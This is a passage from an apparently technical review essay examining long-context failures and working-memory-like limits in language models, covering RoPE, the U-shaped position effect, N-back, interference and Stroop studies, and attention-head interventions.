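Adjusting a model's position numbers for longer inputs may not be enough without training on long texts. *EngGPT2* (2026) compares two versions of a model, both stretched with YaRN to handle 64K tokens. The version trained on long texts did much better, though the developers had also stretched the other version's positions eight times as much. Once training on long texts begins, the improvement can be quick. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), RULER scores came within about a point of their final values after roughly 30 billion of 117 billion tokens. However, *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports that recall still fell from 96.6% at 8K to 46.9% at 131K in a long-context version of an Nvidia model.

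Wu, Du and Peng argue that RoPE itself imposes a limit. Fast pairs help a head distinguish neighbouring positions, but over long distances their contributions fluctuate almost like noise and can change which of two tokens gets more attention. Slow pairs are steadier but barely change from one position to the next. They prove that, under certain conditions, a comparison between two tokens can't be both stable and sensitive to position beyond some length. The proof covers one comparison in one head, and a model has hundreds of heads that can specialize, so it doesn't set a maximum length for the whole model. Strengthening or weakening the fast pairs raised accuracy by up to 25 points without further training, but that is the best result from a search over many settings.

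### Where the U-shape comes from

If rare distances alone caused the failures, accuracy should be lowest when the answer is in the first passage, which is farthest from a question at the end. It would not follow a U-shaped curve. An and colleagues did find most failures in the first third of the input, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the answer was in the first passage.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, offer a different explanation based on training. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random starting weights on lists of 64 nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model must return the whole list in any order. In running span, it returns only the last one to seven words.

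Models trained on free recall remembered nearly every word and tended to start from the beginning of the list. Those trained on running span did best with the most recent words. When recalling the whole list, GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together did best with the first and last words, which produced a U-shaped curve. Llama trained on both tasks still recalled almost everything, but it now started from either the beginning or the end. All the lists had the same length in training and testing, so unfamiliar lengths can't have caused the curve.

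Architecture also affects whether a model favours the beginning of a list. A recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time, favoured the beginning after training on free recall. T5, whose encoder lets every word attend to words on both sides, did not. In GPT-2 and Llama, part of the preference for early words seems to depend on attention sinks, which are initial tokens that attract a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with strong sinks, free recall got worse, especially at the start of the list, but running span hardly changed. The GPT-2 models also lost their U-shape on the combined task.

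The researchers call the U-shape an adaptation because it follows from what the training tasks require. The same architectures can recall the middle of the list when trained on free recall alone, so the information is still accessible. They draw on a similar account of human memory, in which it is useful to remember recent items best because they are more likely to be needed again. When every item is equally likely to be needed, theoretical work suggests that starting at the beginning of a list is an optimal way to recall as many items as possible.

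"Adaptation" doesn't quite fit the GPT-2 results, though, because the combined task still rewarded the models for recalling every word, so forgetting the middle didn't help them. Learning a second task seems to have reduced their accuracy on the first, while Llama avoided most of that loss. This could reflect a limit on what a small network can learn rather than on what it can keep available while answering.

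The U-shape may also have a cause that precedes training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how strongly each position affects the output at the last token in an untrained 24-layer network. The effect was largest at the two ends, with or without RoPE. Early tokens can affect the output by many routes because every later token can attend to them, while the last token affects it directly through its own residual stream. Pretraining deepened the dip in the middle. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also derives U-shaped profiles from the architecture, but includes position encoding among the causes. However, Chowdhury measured influence, not accuracy, and the near-perfect free recall in Salvatore and colleagues' models suggests training can overcome this bias, at least in short lists.

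### Is there a critical threshold?

In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) claimed that Qwen2.5-7B's performance collapses at a critical context length. They scored its answers to reading questions from 0 to 1 by how much they overlapped with reference answers. The score fell from 0.556 at 40% of the 128K-token window to 0.302 at 50%, and they put the threshold at 43.2%, or about 55,000 tokens.

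The measured drop is large, but the experiment doesn't isolate length. Wang and colleagues avoided cutting or padding texts, so each length had different texts and questions. The short texts came from one dataset and the long ones from another. The dataset changes well below the threshold, so that change can't explain the drop there, but longer stories may have harder questions. The five methods used to detect the threshold agree closely, but four share a filtering procedure and look for peaks only between 30% and 60% of the window, and the fifth looks between 35% and 55%, so they could hardly have put the threshold outside that range.

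Wang and colleagues propose three causes, but they measured none of them: thinning attention, an information bottleneck and repeating rotary angles. They calculate that the angles repeat after 62,832 tokens, close to the observed threshold. That figure fits a rotary base of 10,000, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a base of 1,000,000 for the finished model. With that base, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions would take several million tokens to complete a turn.

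The same report suggests a simpler explanation, that the model hadn't trained on texts this long. Its training texts had at most 32,768 tokens, well short of the supposed threshold, and the developers extended the window to 131,072 afterwards. Yang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model also declined past 32,768 tokens before it was trained on longer texts. After that training, its score at 64K rose from 76.4 to 93.0. Because the threshold moved with training, it isn't a fixed fraction of the window.

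### Could practice explain the same results?

To separate this account from load, researchers need to change the training while keeping the architecture and the task fixed. If unfamiliar distances cause the failures, the length at which a model fails should change with its training. It did in An and colleagues' two models and across Yang and colleagues' four stages. Many reports from developers don't allow this comparison. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives results only for lengths that each version had already seen, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an increase from 128K to a million tokens that came with a new attention design.

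A defender of the load account can reply that human capacity also depends on practice. Sidney Smith learned to repeat 40 binary digits, but in groups of five these make only eight chunks, so practice may have taught him to group the digits without enlarging his memory. Training might likewise teach a model to represent long texts more efficiently, in which case a shift in its limit wouldn't be evidence against the load account.

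Two results are harder to explain as an effect of practice. STRING added 15 points to Llama 3.1 70B's score without any training and without changing the text or the question. Mehta and colleagues trained their models only on short texts, yet the models improved on longer ones. In both cases, the improvement came from changing how the model represented distance.

However, unfamiliar distances can't explain every failure. At a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 was much better at naming direct links in a network than at following them step by step. Similar distractors also hurt performance more than random ones do at the same length.

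If long training enlarges a general capacity, as the practice reply suggests, it should also help with demanding short tasks. The model that plans delivery routes should lose less accuracy when it also has to count parcels, even if all the orders fit on one page. If training only makes long distances familiar, counting should reduce accuracy as much as before. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the score at 4K fell from 96.8 to 95.6, which shows no general improvement. But the score started so close to the maximum that a harder short task would be a better test.

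## Do models behave as if their working memory were limited?

In people, limited working memory has recognizable signs, such as a span of a few items and particular kinds of errors. Psychologists have standard tasks that reveal these signs, and researchers have given many of these tasks to language models.

### The N-back task

In an N-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the test-taker says whether each matches the letter N steps earlier. If N is 2 and the letters are B, F, B, K, K, the third letter is a match because the first was also B. The fifth is not a match, but it repeats the letter just before it, so psychologists call it a lure. People have to remember the last N letters and update them at every step, and their performance usually drops sharply when N reaches 3.

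Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) were the first to give a language model the n-back test, in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*. At each level from 1-back to 3-back, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 50 sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches in each. They scored it by d′, which measures how well a test-taker tells matches from non-matches and is zero for pure guessing. They took a model's capacity to be the N at which d′ drops to about 1. For GPT-3.5-Turbo this happened at 3-back, so they concluded that its limit was "strikingly similar" to people's. Neither telling the model after each letter whether it had been right nor asking for its reasoning changed this limit much.

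The agreement on the number three is less striking than it sounds, because a stricter or looser threshold would have given a different capacity. GPT-4 did far better, but the researchers didn't test it beyond 3-back because of the cost. The model also had every letter in its context throughout, so it can't have lost them the way people do.

GPT-3.5-Turbo may not have been consistently doing the task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) reused the same sequences but had models name the letter they were comparing, as in "k and a are different". The table shows how often five of their eight models named the right letter.

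| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When told to do 2-back or 3-back, Qwen 1.5 14B almost always named the letter one step back. In the sequence above, it would miss the match at the third letter and report a false one at the fifth. Ten short practice rounds with feedback didn't get it to answer correctly twice in a row. We would say a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions.

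Gemma 2 27B began a 2-back sequence by doing the right task, but about halfway through it was naming the letter one step back more often than the correct one. The more 1-back answers Hu and Lewis wrote into the model's earlier turns, the more its later answers followed the same pattern. They describe GPT-3.5-Turbo as shifting to the 1-back task in the same way. Although people use working memory to keep a goal in mind, the model's instructions never left its context. It seems to have continued the pattern in its own recent answers, which is a different problem from running out of working memory.

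Llama 3.1 70B understood the task, but its accuracy still fell gradually, to 57% at 10-back, so misunderstanding doesn't explain everything. Practice sequences of increasing difficulty raised its 10-back accuracy to 72%. Models' errors also cluster on lures. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) attributes these errors to trouble reading out the right letter rather than locating it.

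### Old values that interfere with new ones

Someone who has just changed their phone number may keep giving out the old one. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and people with a larger working memory are generally less prone to it. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested models for it with a long stream of updates such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and, later, "visual art: Pollock". Each of the 46 categories, or keys, received between 3 and 400 values in shuffled order. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key.

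Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so a given model lost about as many points going from 3 updates to 6 as going from 200 to 400. When there were few updates, most wrong answers were values that had come just before the latest one. As the number of updates grew, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually many were values that had never appeared.

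Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, while the length of the context window made no detectable difference. Size class and window length together explained only 26% of the variation between models.

When Wang and Sun inserted instructions to disregard all earlier values of a key, accuracy after 100 updates rose by less than 10 points, and many of the wrong answers were now values from just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. It made the first task look finished by adding a question about the current values, an invented answer and a new request. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The exchange left all the old values in the context and made the text longer, so having less to hold can't explain the improvement.

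More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control at a fixed length. Every text had 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys but scored below 5% with all 46. Neither length nor the amount of interfering text can explain that drop, because the text was equally long and each key had just as many old values in both cases.

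This is probably their best evidence for the load account, since the text is the same and performance drops when the model has more to track. However, a model that reports 46 keys also writes a much longer answer, and by the end its context includes its own earlier answers, some of them wrong. Scoring only the first key in each answer would help separate these explanations. If accuracy on that key also fell as the model had more keys to track, the length of the answer couldn't be the reason.

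### Is there one capacity behind the curves?

Wang and Sun conclude that models have a single limited capacity for resisting interference, much like human working memory. They base this on accuracy declining in a similar way whether they add updates, add keys or lengthen the values.

However, similar curves can have different causes. Wang and Sun lengthened the values by running several words together, as in "AppleOrangeBanana". Every model scored below 40% with ten words per value and below 5% with forty. If a model had a 90% chance of getting each word right and needed all of them, it would get 35% of ten-word values right (0.9 to the tenth power) and 1.5% of forty-word values, even if the words did not share a limited capacity. A better test would increase updates and keys at the same time and check whether accuracy falls more than their separate effects predict. Wang and Sun varied the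 number of keys at both 125 and 350 updates, which might have allowed this test, but they compared only the shapes of the curves.

The effect of update order is also hard to explain by a limited store. Accuracy declined gradually when the updates were shuffled, but when they came in strict sequence, it stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. A store that fills up with updates should fill equally fast in either order, so even if that explains the abrupt drop, the gradual decline needs a further explanation.

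Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested the idea of a single capacity more directly. They gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first or the latest value of each key. Asking for the first tests retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts memory for old. Average accuracy on first values was 96% with 50 values per key and fell to 25% with 300. Average accuracy on latest values fell from 94% with three values per key to 3% with 300.

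If both kinds of interference drew on one capacity, models that did well on first values should also have done well on latest ones, but the correlation was only 0.21. OpenAI's o1 tied for the best score on first values and came 35th on latest values. This is evidence against a single capacity, but it is not decisive, because with 39 models the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.49. At 200 or more updates, accuracy on latest values also varied between sessions from more than 85% to less than 5%, and such noise makes any correlation look weaker.

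Some of Chattaraj and Raj's figures also look wrong. Llama 3.2 3B supposedly recalled 0% of first values after three updates and 76% after 300. GPT-5 and o1 have the same overall score on first values, even though GPT-5 recalled 38% of them at the highest level and o1 recalled 100%. Contrary to Wang and Sun, Chattaraj and Raj report that model size predicts recall of first values but not of latest ones. But they list GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters, so this part of their analysis deserves little weight.

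All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest ones. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, because new associations disrupt old ones more than old ones disrupt new. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the models' pattern to the built-in advantage of early tokens, which Chowdhury also found in an untrained network. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost as well on latest values as on first ones (170 against 178, out of a maximum of about 188). So the advantage of early values can be small, and Wang and Sun go too far when they call weak resistance to interference inherent in the transformer design.

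### Longer spans than people have

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated lists of 20, the longest tested, without error. The models were also close to perfect on the other tasks, including N-back, recalling stories, and finding routes on a map they had studied earlier.

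Asking the models to imitate a person with limited memory mostly failed to make their scores more like people's. Imposing a limit from outside worked better. In one version, the model could save only four short notes and then had to answer from them without seeing the original material. This brought the scores closer to people's, although the pattern of what the models forgot wasn't always human. The need for an external limit suggests that the models don't already have one like ours.

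Models also learn lists differently from people. When people hear the same 16 words several times in a standard test, they recall about 7 after the first round and improve with each repetition. *CogBattery* (2026) reports that models recall 13.5 after the first round and don't improve.

Older and smaller models have long spans as well. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from 2024, and all six repeated 50 digits at least 99% of the time. Reversing the digits was much harder. The models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 83% with 15 digits, a length at which people would almost always fail. When the models had to check sums while remembering digits, they got 92% to 99% correct, compared with about 53% for people.

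On 2-back, however, all six scored below people, at 68% to 89% compared with 91%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67% on 3-back. If a third of the letters were matches, as in Gong and colleagues' design, a model could get that score by never reporting a match. These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' study, in which even models of similar size had near-perfect scores. N-back scores probably depend a lot on the model and on how the experimenter presents the task.

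The same six models did badly on two tasks that require control more than storage. In the Wisconsin card sorting task, the test-taker has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. Given the same instructions as people, the six models got between 12% and 32%. Choosing a rule at random would give about 33%. The models rarely made the common human mistake of sticking with the old rule, mostly because they hadn't learned it.

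In the flanker task, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a row such as B B C B B. When the surrounding letters called for the other response, people were right 93% to 96% of the time, while the models were right 40% to 60% of the time, about the level of guessing between two possible answers. Letting a model reason first largely solved this. De Langis and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was right 47% of the time and a version trained to reason was right 91% of the time, though the latter wrote several hundred tokens to find the middle letter. Reasoning helped much less with card sorting.

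In people, working memory capacity correlates with performance on tests like these. De Langis and colleagues found no such correlation across six models, but that is too small a sample to rule one out.

Models may hold less in working memory than people do when the information isn't written down. A person asked to think of a number from one to ten can keep it in mind while someone else guesses. Most memory tests don't check whether models can do this, because the letters or digits are in the context. A model that replies "I have one" without writing the number down may not have chosen any. Its cached keys and values could in principle encode a choice, but they depend only on the text and the weights, so identical conversations would have to produce the same choice. An experimenter could test this by copying the conversation ten times and asking about a different number in each copy. A person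 holding one number would say yes in exactly one copy, but the transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that a model would. The problem disappears if the model writes the number in its private reasoning and can still read it later.

### Reading colours from a list

The Stroop task measures how well people suppress an automatic response. They see colour words in coloured ink, such as "RED" in blue, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so practised that the word interferes with naming the ink. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026), Patel, Wang and Fan gave models images of lists of these words and found that the models failed as the lists grew longer.

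PNAS Nexus' news release *AI fails classic attention test* reports that when colour words were printed in mismatched colours, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate on longer lists but fell to 24% at forty words. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that people stay at around 95% even in very long sessions. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, the models got almost none of the mismatched ones right.

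The researchers attribute this to a lack of executive control, the ability to stick to a goal despite a stronger habit. But the models had to read the colours from an image, so poor vision could also be responsible. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, accuracy stayed excellent when word and ink matched. That doesn't rule out poor vision, because a model can get those items right by reading the words. A better control used strings of the letter X in coloured ink. The models were nearly perfect on these, Patel says in Dolan (2026), *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, so they can identify the colours when there is no word to read.

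The conflict could still originate in the part of the model that processes images, before the instruction to name colours has any effect. Results from other image tests vary widely. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026), accuracy on ink colour ranged from 24% to 97%, and rewording the instruction raised one model's accuracy from 31% to 60%. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that conflict lowered accuracy, but that 37 of 43 models reported the word and the colour about equally well. If an overpowering habit of reading were the cause, accuracy should have fallen more for the colour than for the word.

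Vision can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in text. In *CogBattery*'s written version, models' accuracy fell from 93% on matching items to 56% on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. The difference between models and people was smaller for models with at least 27 billion parameters.

None of these other tests explains why longer lists are so much worse. The models may drift into the wrong task, as Gemma did on N-back. Once a model has written a few words instead of their colours, its own answers look like examples of reading. Mixed lists would make this worse, because when a word matches its colour, the correct answer also looks like reading. This drift would explain the near-zero scores, but the published accuracies can't confirm it. Researchers could test it by filling in the first half of the answer with correct colours and checking whether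 the model continues correctly.

The main results also come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already well behind the best models when the journal published the study. Patel and colleagues had posted their preprint in March 2025. In September 2025 they ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements. GPT-5 made no errors when it wrote a program to read the colours. Patel considers this cheating, like a person blurring their eyes to avoid reading the words. That objection is fair if the aim is to study control inside the network, but a model in ordinary use can write programs and notes.

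### Which human patterns appear in models

The table compares the main patterns in people with what researchers have found in models.

| Pattern in people | In models |
|---|---|
| N-back gets harder as N rises | Present in many models, partly because some do the wrong task; nearly absent up to 3-back in the best |
| Similar or outdated items cause errors | Present |
| Conflicting cues cause errors | Present, and often much larger than in people |
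| Only a few items can be held at once | Absent for anything in the context |
| Recall improves when a list is repeated | Absent, though models recall far more than people on the first attempt |
| Instructions to forget help | Mostly absent |
| New information disrupts old more than the reverse | Reversed |

The patterns that models share with people mostly involve competition between items or responses, while the human patterns that models lack involve running out of storage. This fits interference better than it fits limited storage. It doesn't yet rule out another kind of shared capacity, such as a limit on how many things a model can track at once. Such a limit would produce the result of Wang and Sun's fixed-length control.

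## Is the limit inside models the same kind of limit as in people?

Models and people make similar mistakes on the N-back task, but the causes may differ. Suppose a model doing 2-back reads K, D, M, K. It should compare the last K with the D two steps back and answer "no match". The K three steps back is a lure, and many models answer "match" because of it.

The limit in models could come from either imprecise attention or interference. If attention is imprecise, it can't single out the letter two steps back, so it lands partly or wholly on a neighbour and the model reads K instead of D. If interference is the cause, attention does reach the D, but other recent letters are mixed into the same vector and corrupt the decision. Oberauer and colleagues consider interference the best explanation for the limit in people, so a shared mechanism becomes more plausible if interference explains the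 limit in models too.

### Scattered attention in a one-layer model

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed the precision explanation, drawing on a theory that human working memory is limited by attention rather than storage. They trained very small transformers, most with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward network, only on N-back. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the letter N steps back, and the models were more accurate where that letter got more weight. At higher N, accuracy was lower and attention was more spread out.

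They measured the spread by its entropy, the sum of $-a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$ over all attention weights. It is zero if every letter puts all its weight on one token, and it rises as the weight spreads over more tokens. They suggested that this spread causes the decline, but both could occur because the model hasn't learned the task well. Most of their versions with more heads or a second layer scored above 95% at every N. They also warned against comparing such simple models directly with pretrained ones.

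Two years later, Gong tested the explanation again in 300 one-layer models, using the measure d′:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the hit rate, the share of true matches that the model labels as matches. $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-matches that it labels as matches. The function $z$ converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 23% give 0.88 + 0.74, or a d′ of 1.62. A model that always answered "no match" would have a d′ of zero, however many answers it got right.

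Attending to the right place is useless by itself in a one-layer model, because the model's output is a weighted average of letters, and an average can't show whether two letters are the same. If the decision assigns one number to each letter, a 1 and a 3 have the same average as two 2s. When Gong forced attention to split between the current letter and the one N steps back, d′ was close to zero at every N. How sharply a model separated position N from its neighbours also didn't predict its errors. So the precision explanation doesn't account for the decline with N, even in the kind of model it was designed for.

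### Why architecture alone can't set the limit

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a two-layer transformer can learn to solve working memory tasks perfectly, but that a varied set of pretrained models still fails at them.

Gong explains how two layers can do this. A head in the first layer copies the letter from N steps back into the current letter's vector. That vector now contains both letters, so the next layer can compare them. In Gong's own two-layer models, d′ stayed high from 1-back to 6-back, between 4.5 and 7.2 depending on the position encoding. One model trained on all six levels, with a cue for which to use, scored 7.7 to 7.8 at every level.

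The pretrained models in Gong's study have between 6 and 48 layers, so they have more than enough parts for this method. If the transformer design itself imposed the limit, the two-layer network should have it too. The limit must therefore depend on the weights a model has learned. Design still matters somewhat, because two-layer models failed at every N if they had no position encoding or one that only favours nearby tokens.

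But a network that does only N-back can use its whole vector for that task, while a pretrained model also uses its vectors for grammar, facts and everything else. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a general-purpose model could avoid the limit as easily.

Xiong and colleagues also found that pretrained models' errors favoured recent items and that the models' internal representations of different items overlapped. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance. These results suggest interference, but the precision explanation also predicts errors toward nearby letters.

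### Where models look when they make mistakes

Gong's October 2026 study compares the two explanations directly in 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved sequences and then a test sequence of 24 letters, with one letter and its answer per line. The earlier answers were always correct, so a model couldn't switch to the wrong task by copying its own mistakes. Median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. On 2-back, models typically answered "match" to 79% of lures one step away from the target position, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

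Gong searched for the attention heads that do the task by running the model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter (the one N steps back), copying one head's output from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changed. Gong then recorded where the five most important heads attended when models made mistakes, and counted attention as on target if the target's line got at least as much as the line on either side.

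When models missed a true match, attention was off target in only 16% of cases at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. In the rest, the heads attended to the right letter, but either their output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right answer and later layers lost it. The interference explanation predicts this pattern.

Those percentages are medians, and the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, doesn't fit them. Its attention was off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Picking one of the three lines at random would be off target about 67% of the time. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top five may be less representative of the whole model. Still, the evidence from attention is weakest in the model closest to the ones people use.

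On lures, by contrast, a neighbouring line drew more attention than the target in 91% to 96% of false alarms. Gong argues that these heads search by content, so on a lure trial they attend to an earlier K that is in the wrong place. The misplaced attention therefore doesn't clearly support the precision explanation. It also doesn't produce an error by itself, since the heads were on target only about 25% of the time even when models correctly answered "no match". The model also needs information about how far back the K was.

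To check whether it does, Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's vector at the current letter to distinguish matches from lures. The score is the chance that a random match ranks above a random lure, so guessing gives 0.5. At 2-back, the models' own answers scored a median of 0.63 and the probe scored 1.00. At 3-back, the figures were 0.58 and 0.98. The probe also recognized 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches at 2-back, and 86% at 3-back. For the GPT-2 models at 3-back, it recognized only 53% to 69%.

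The probe shows that the vector contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the rest of the network could have used it, because the probe was trained separately to make exactly this distinction.

### Removing the competing letters

Gong also changed the models while they were running. The table shows the median effect of each change and its control on d′.

| Change | Effect on d′ | Control | Effect on d′ |
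|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 | Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 | Flatten the same heads | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 | Remove random information of the same size | −0.03 |
| | | Remove the target letter's identity instead | −1.54 |

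Gong lowered the softmax temperature to sharpen attention. To weaken letter identity, Gong found the directions in the model's vectors that distinguish the 20 letters, then halved the components in those directions at every layer for every earlier letter except the target. The model still had the information that a letter appeared three steps back, but less clear information that it was, say, a K. The median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed.

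A simple model explains why the two changes differ so much:

$$d' = \frac{S + \beta}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

$S$ is how far the target letter pushes matches and non-matches apart, and $\beta$ is the effect of the other letters on that gap, which is negative when lures make non-matches look like matches. $\sigma_D$ is the spread from the other letters, and $\sigma_z$ is the spread from all remaining noise. If $S$ is 3, $\beta$ is −1 and both spreads are 1, d′ is 1.41. Halving the other letters' content also halves $\beta$ and $\sigma_D$, which raises d′ to 2.24. If one head supplies a tenth of that content, sharpening that head perfectly raises d′ from 1.41 to only 1.56.

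The experiment separates the two explanations less cleanly than the table suggests. Blurring every letter except the target makes the target stand out, which would also help a model that couldn't find the right position. Gong accepts that the method requires knowing the target and offers it only as a causal test. The blurring also changes the keys used to compute attention, so it probably draws attention away from lures as well as removing their content. Sharpening wouldn't help on lure trials under either explanation, because the lure already gets the most attention on those trials. Its failure is therefore evidence against attention being too diffuse, but not against attention being aimed at the wrong letter. A cleaner test would hold the attention weights fixed and blur only the content that the heads pass on.

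Removing the competing content also didn't make performance decline less steeply as N increased. In the 13 models with usable scores at both 2-back and 4-back, median d′ fell from 2.06 to 0.94 normally, and from 2.87 to 1.35 with half of the other letters' identity removed. Both drops are slightly more than half. Interference from letter content therefore explains many of the errors, but it doesn't yet explain why 4-back is harder than 2-back.

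All of this evidence comes from one family of tasks, and the best current models are nearly perfect up to 3-back. Removing competing content helped larger models more, raising Qwen2.5-14B's d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, but nobody has run the experiment on a larger model.

### Why attention predicted errors in a different task

Liu found that attention on the evidence predicted how badly models did at looking up a code, which seems to contradict Gong's finding that attention usually reaches the target even when the model misses it. When competing sentences filled the context, attention on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31, depending on the model. Considering the number of contradictory sentences as well as attention on the evidence hardly improved the prediction.

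The tasks are different, though. Liu's models had to copy a code, so the answer depends directly on which sentence they attend to. Gong's models had to find two letters and then compare them, and the comparison can fail even when they find the right letters. When Liu's sentences contradicted each other, the models also had to guess, whereas in N-back position always determines the answer.

In both studies, a competing item that matches the search draws attention away from the target. A second code for the river draws attention from the first, and the earlier K draws attention from the D. But Liu only measured attention, so this shift may not have caused the errors. Gong intervened, but on prompts of about a hundred short lines, so the weak effect of sharpening attention may not carry over to long texts.

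### How close is the match with people?

In people, N-back errors also seem to come from competition. In *Control of interference during working memory updating*, Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues (2011) reported four experiments and concluded that a sense that a letter is familiar competes with recall of the context in which it appeared. Constant updating keeps people from binding each letter firmly to its context, so they rely on familiarity too often.

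The heads that search for an earlier K correspond fairly well to familiarity in people. The match is worse for context, because Szmalec and colleagues attribute people's errors to weak binding, while Gong's probe usually recovered the K's position even when the model answered incorrectly. In those cases, the model seems to have had the binding but not used it.

Models also lack one possible cause of human forgetting. In the theory that Chattaraj and Raj use, new material can overwrite memories that haven't yet stabilized, and old and new memories can compete during recall. A standard transformer can have only the second kind of interference, because its cache keeps the old entries.

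Other networks show the effect of a real storage limit on this task. Gong trained LSTMs, which read one letter at a time and store what they need in a fixed set of numbers. An LSTM with 512 numbers solved every level up to 6-back, but with 32, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8. More storage isn't always enough, however, because a selective state-space model, a more recent design, declined steeply even with 512 numbers.

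In people, it's hard to check whether an error came from retrieving the wrong item or misusing the right one. Brain imaging can compare targets with lures, and *N-back task revisited* (2025) associates lures with regions that help resolve conflict, especially the right inferior frontal gyrus. But this comparison doesn't show which letter a person retrieved on a particular trial.

The nearest evidence comes from a study of two macaques, *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory* (Alleman, Panichello and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded from 80 to 181 neurons or small groups of neurons at once while the animals remembered an upper and a lower coloured square. A cue then indicated which colour to report, and sometimes the animals reported the other one. On those trials, activity before the cue gave no consistent sign that the colours had been mixed up. Activity after the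 cue suggested that the animal had selected the wrong colour, which Alleman and colleagues compare to writing a correct shopping list and still buying the wrong things.

This resembles the models' lure errors, where the position was available but the answer was wrong. It is less like their misses, where the heads usually selected the right letter and the error came later. Alleman and colleagues note that artificial networks trained on such tasks make far fewer of these errors than animals do, possibly because a network with one task can specialize. Specialization could also explain why Xiong and colleagues' two-layer transformer succeeds where general-purpose models fail.

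Some evidence from people also favours something like the precision explanation. In *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* (2022), McMaster, Tomić and colleagues cued people with one feature of an item and asked them to report another. People reported the wrong item more often when they remembered the cued feature less precisely, and this imprecision could account for all such errors. According to *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* (2026), the origin of these errors is still under debate. Gong's results can therefore support a resemblance between models and one family of theories about people, but they can't establish a shared mechanism while the one in people remains unsettled.

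### Does "load" add anything to interference?

Oberauer and colleagues use "capacity" only to describe the fact that people can hold a limited amount available, and "memory load" to mean the number of items to remember. In that sense, models do show a load effect on N-back, since d′ falls as N rises. But calling this a load effect doesn't explain why d′ falls. An interference account makes a more specific prediction, that one repeated letter near the target will do more harm than many unrelated letters.

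Wang and Sun would instead treat interference as a sign that a limited resource is running low. Xiong and colleagues offer some indirect support for this view. They found that models that do better on working memory tasks also do better on standard benchmarks, as we would expect if both drew on a general capacity. But better-trained models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation could arise without such a capacity.

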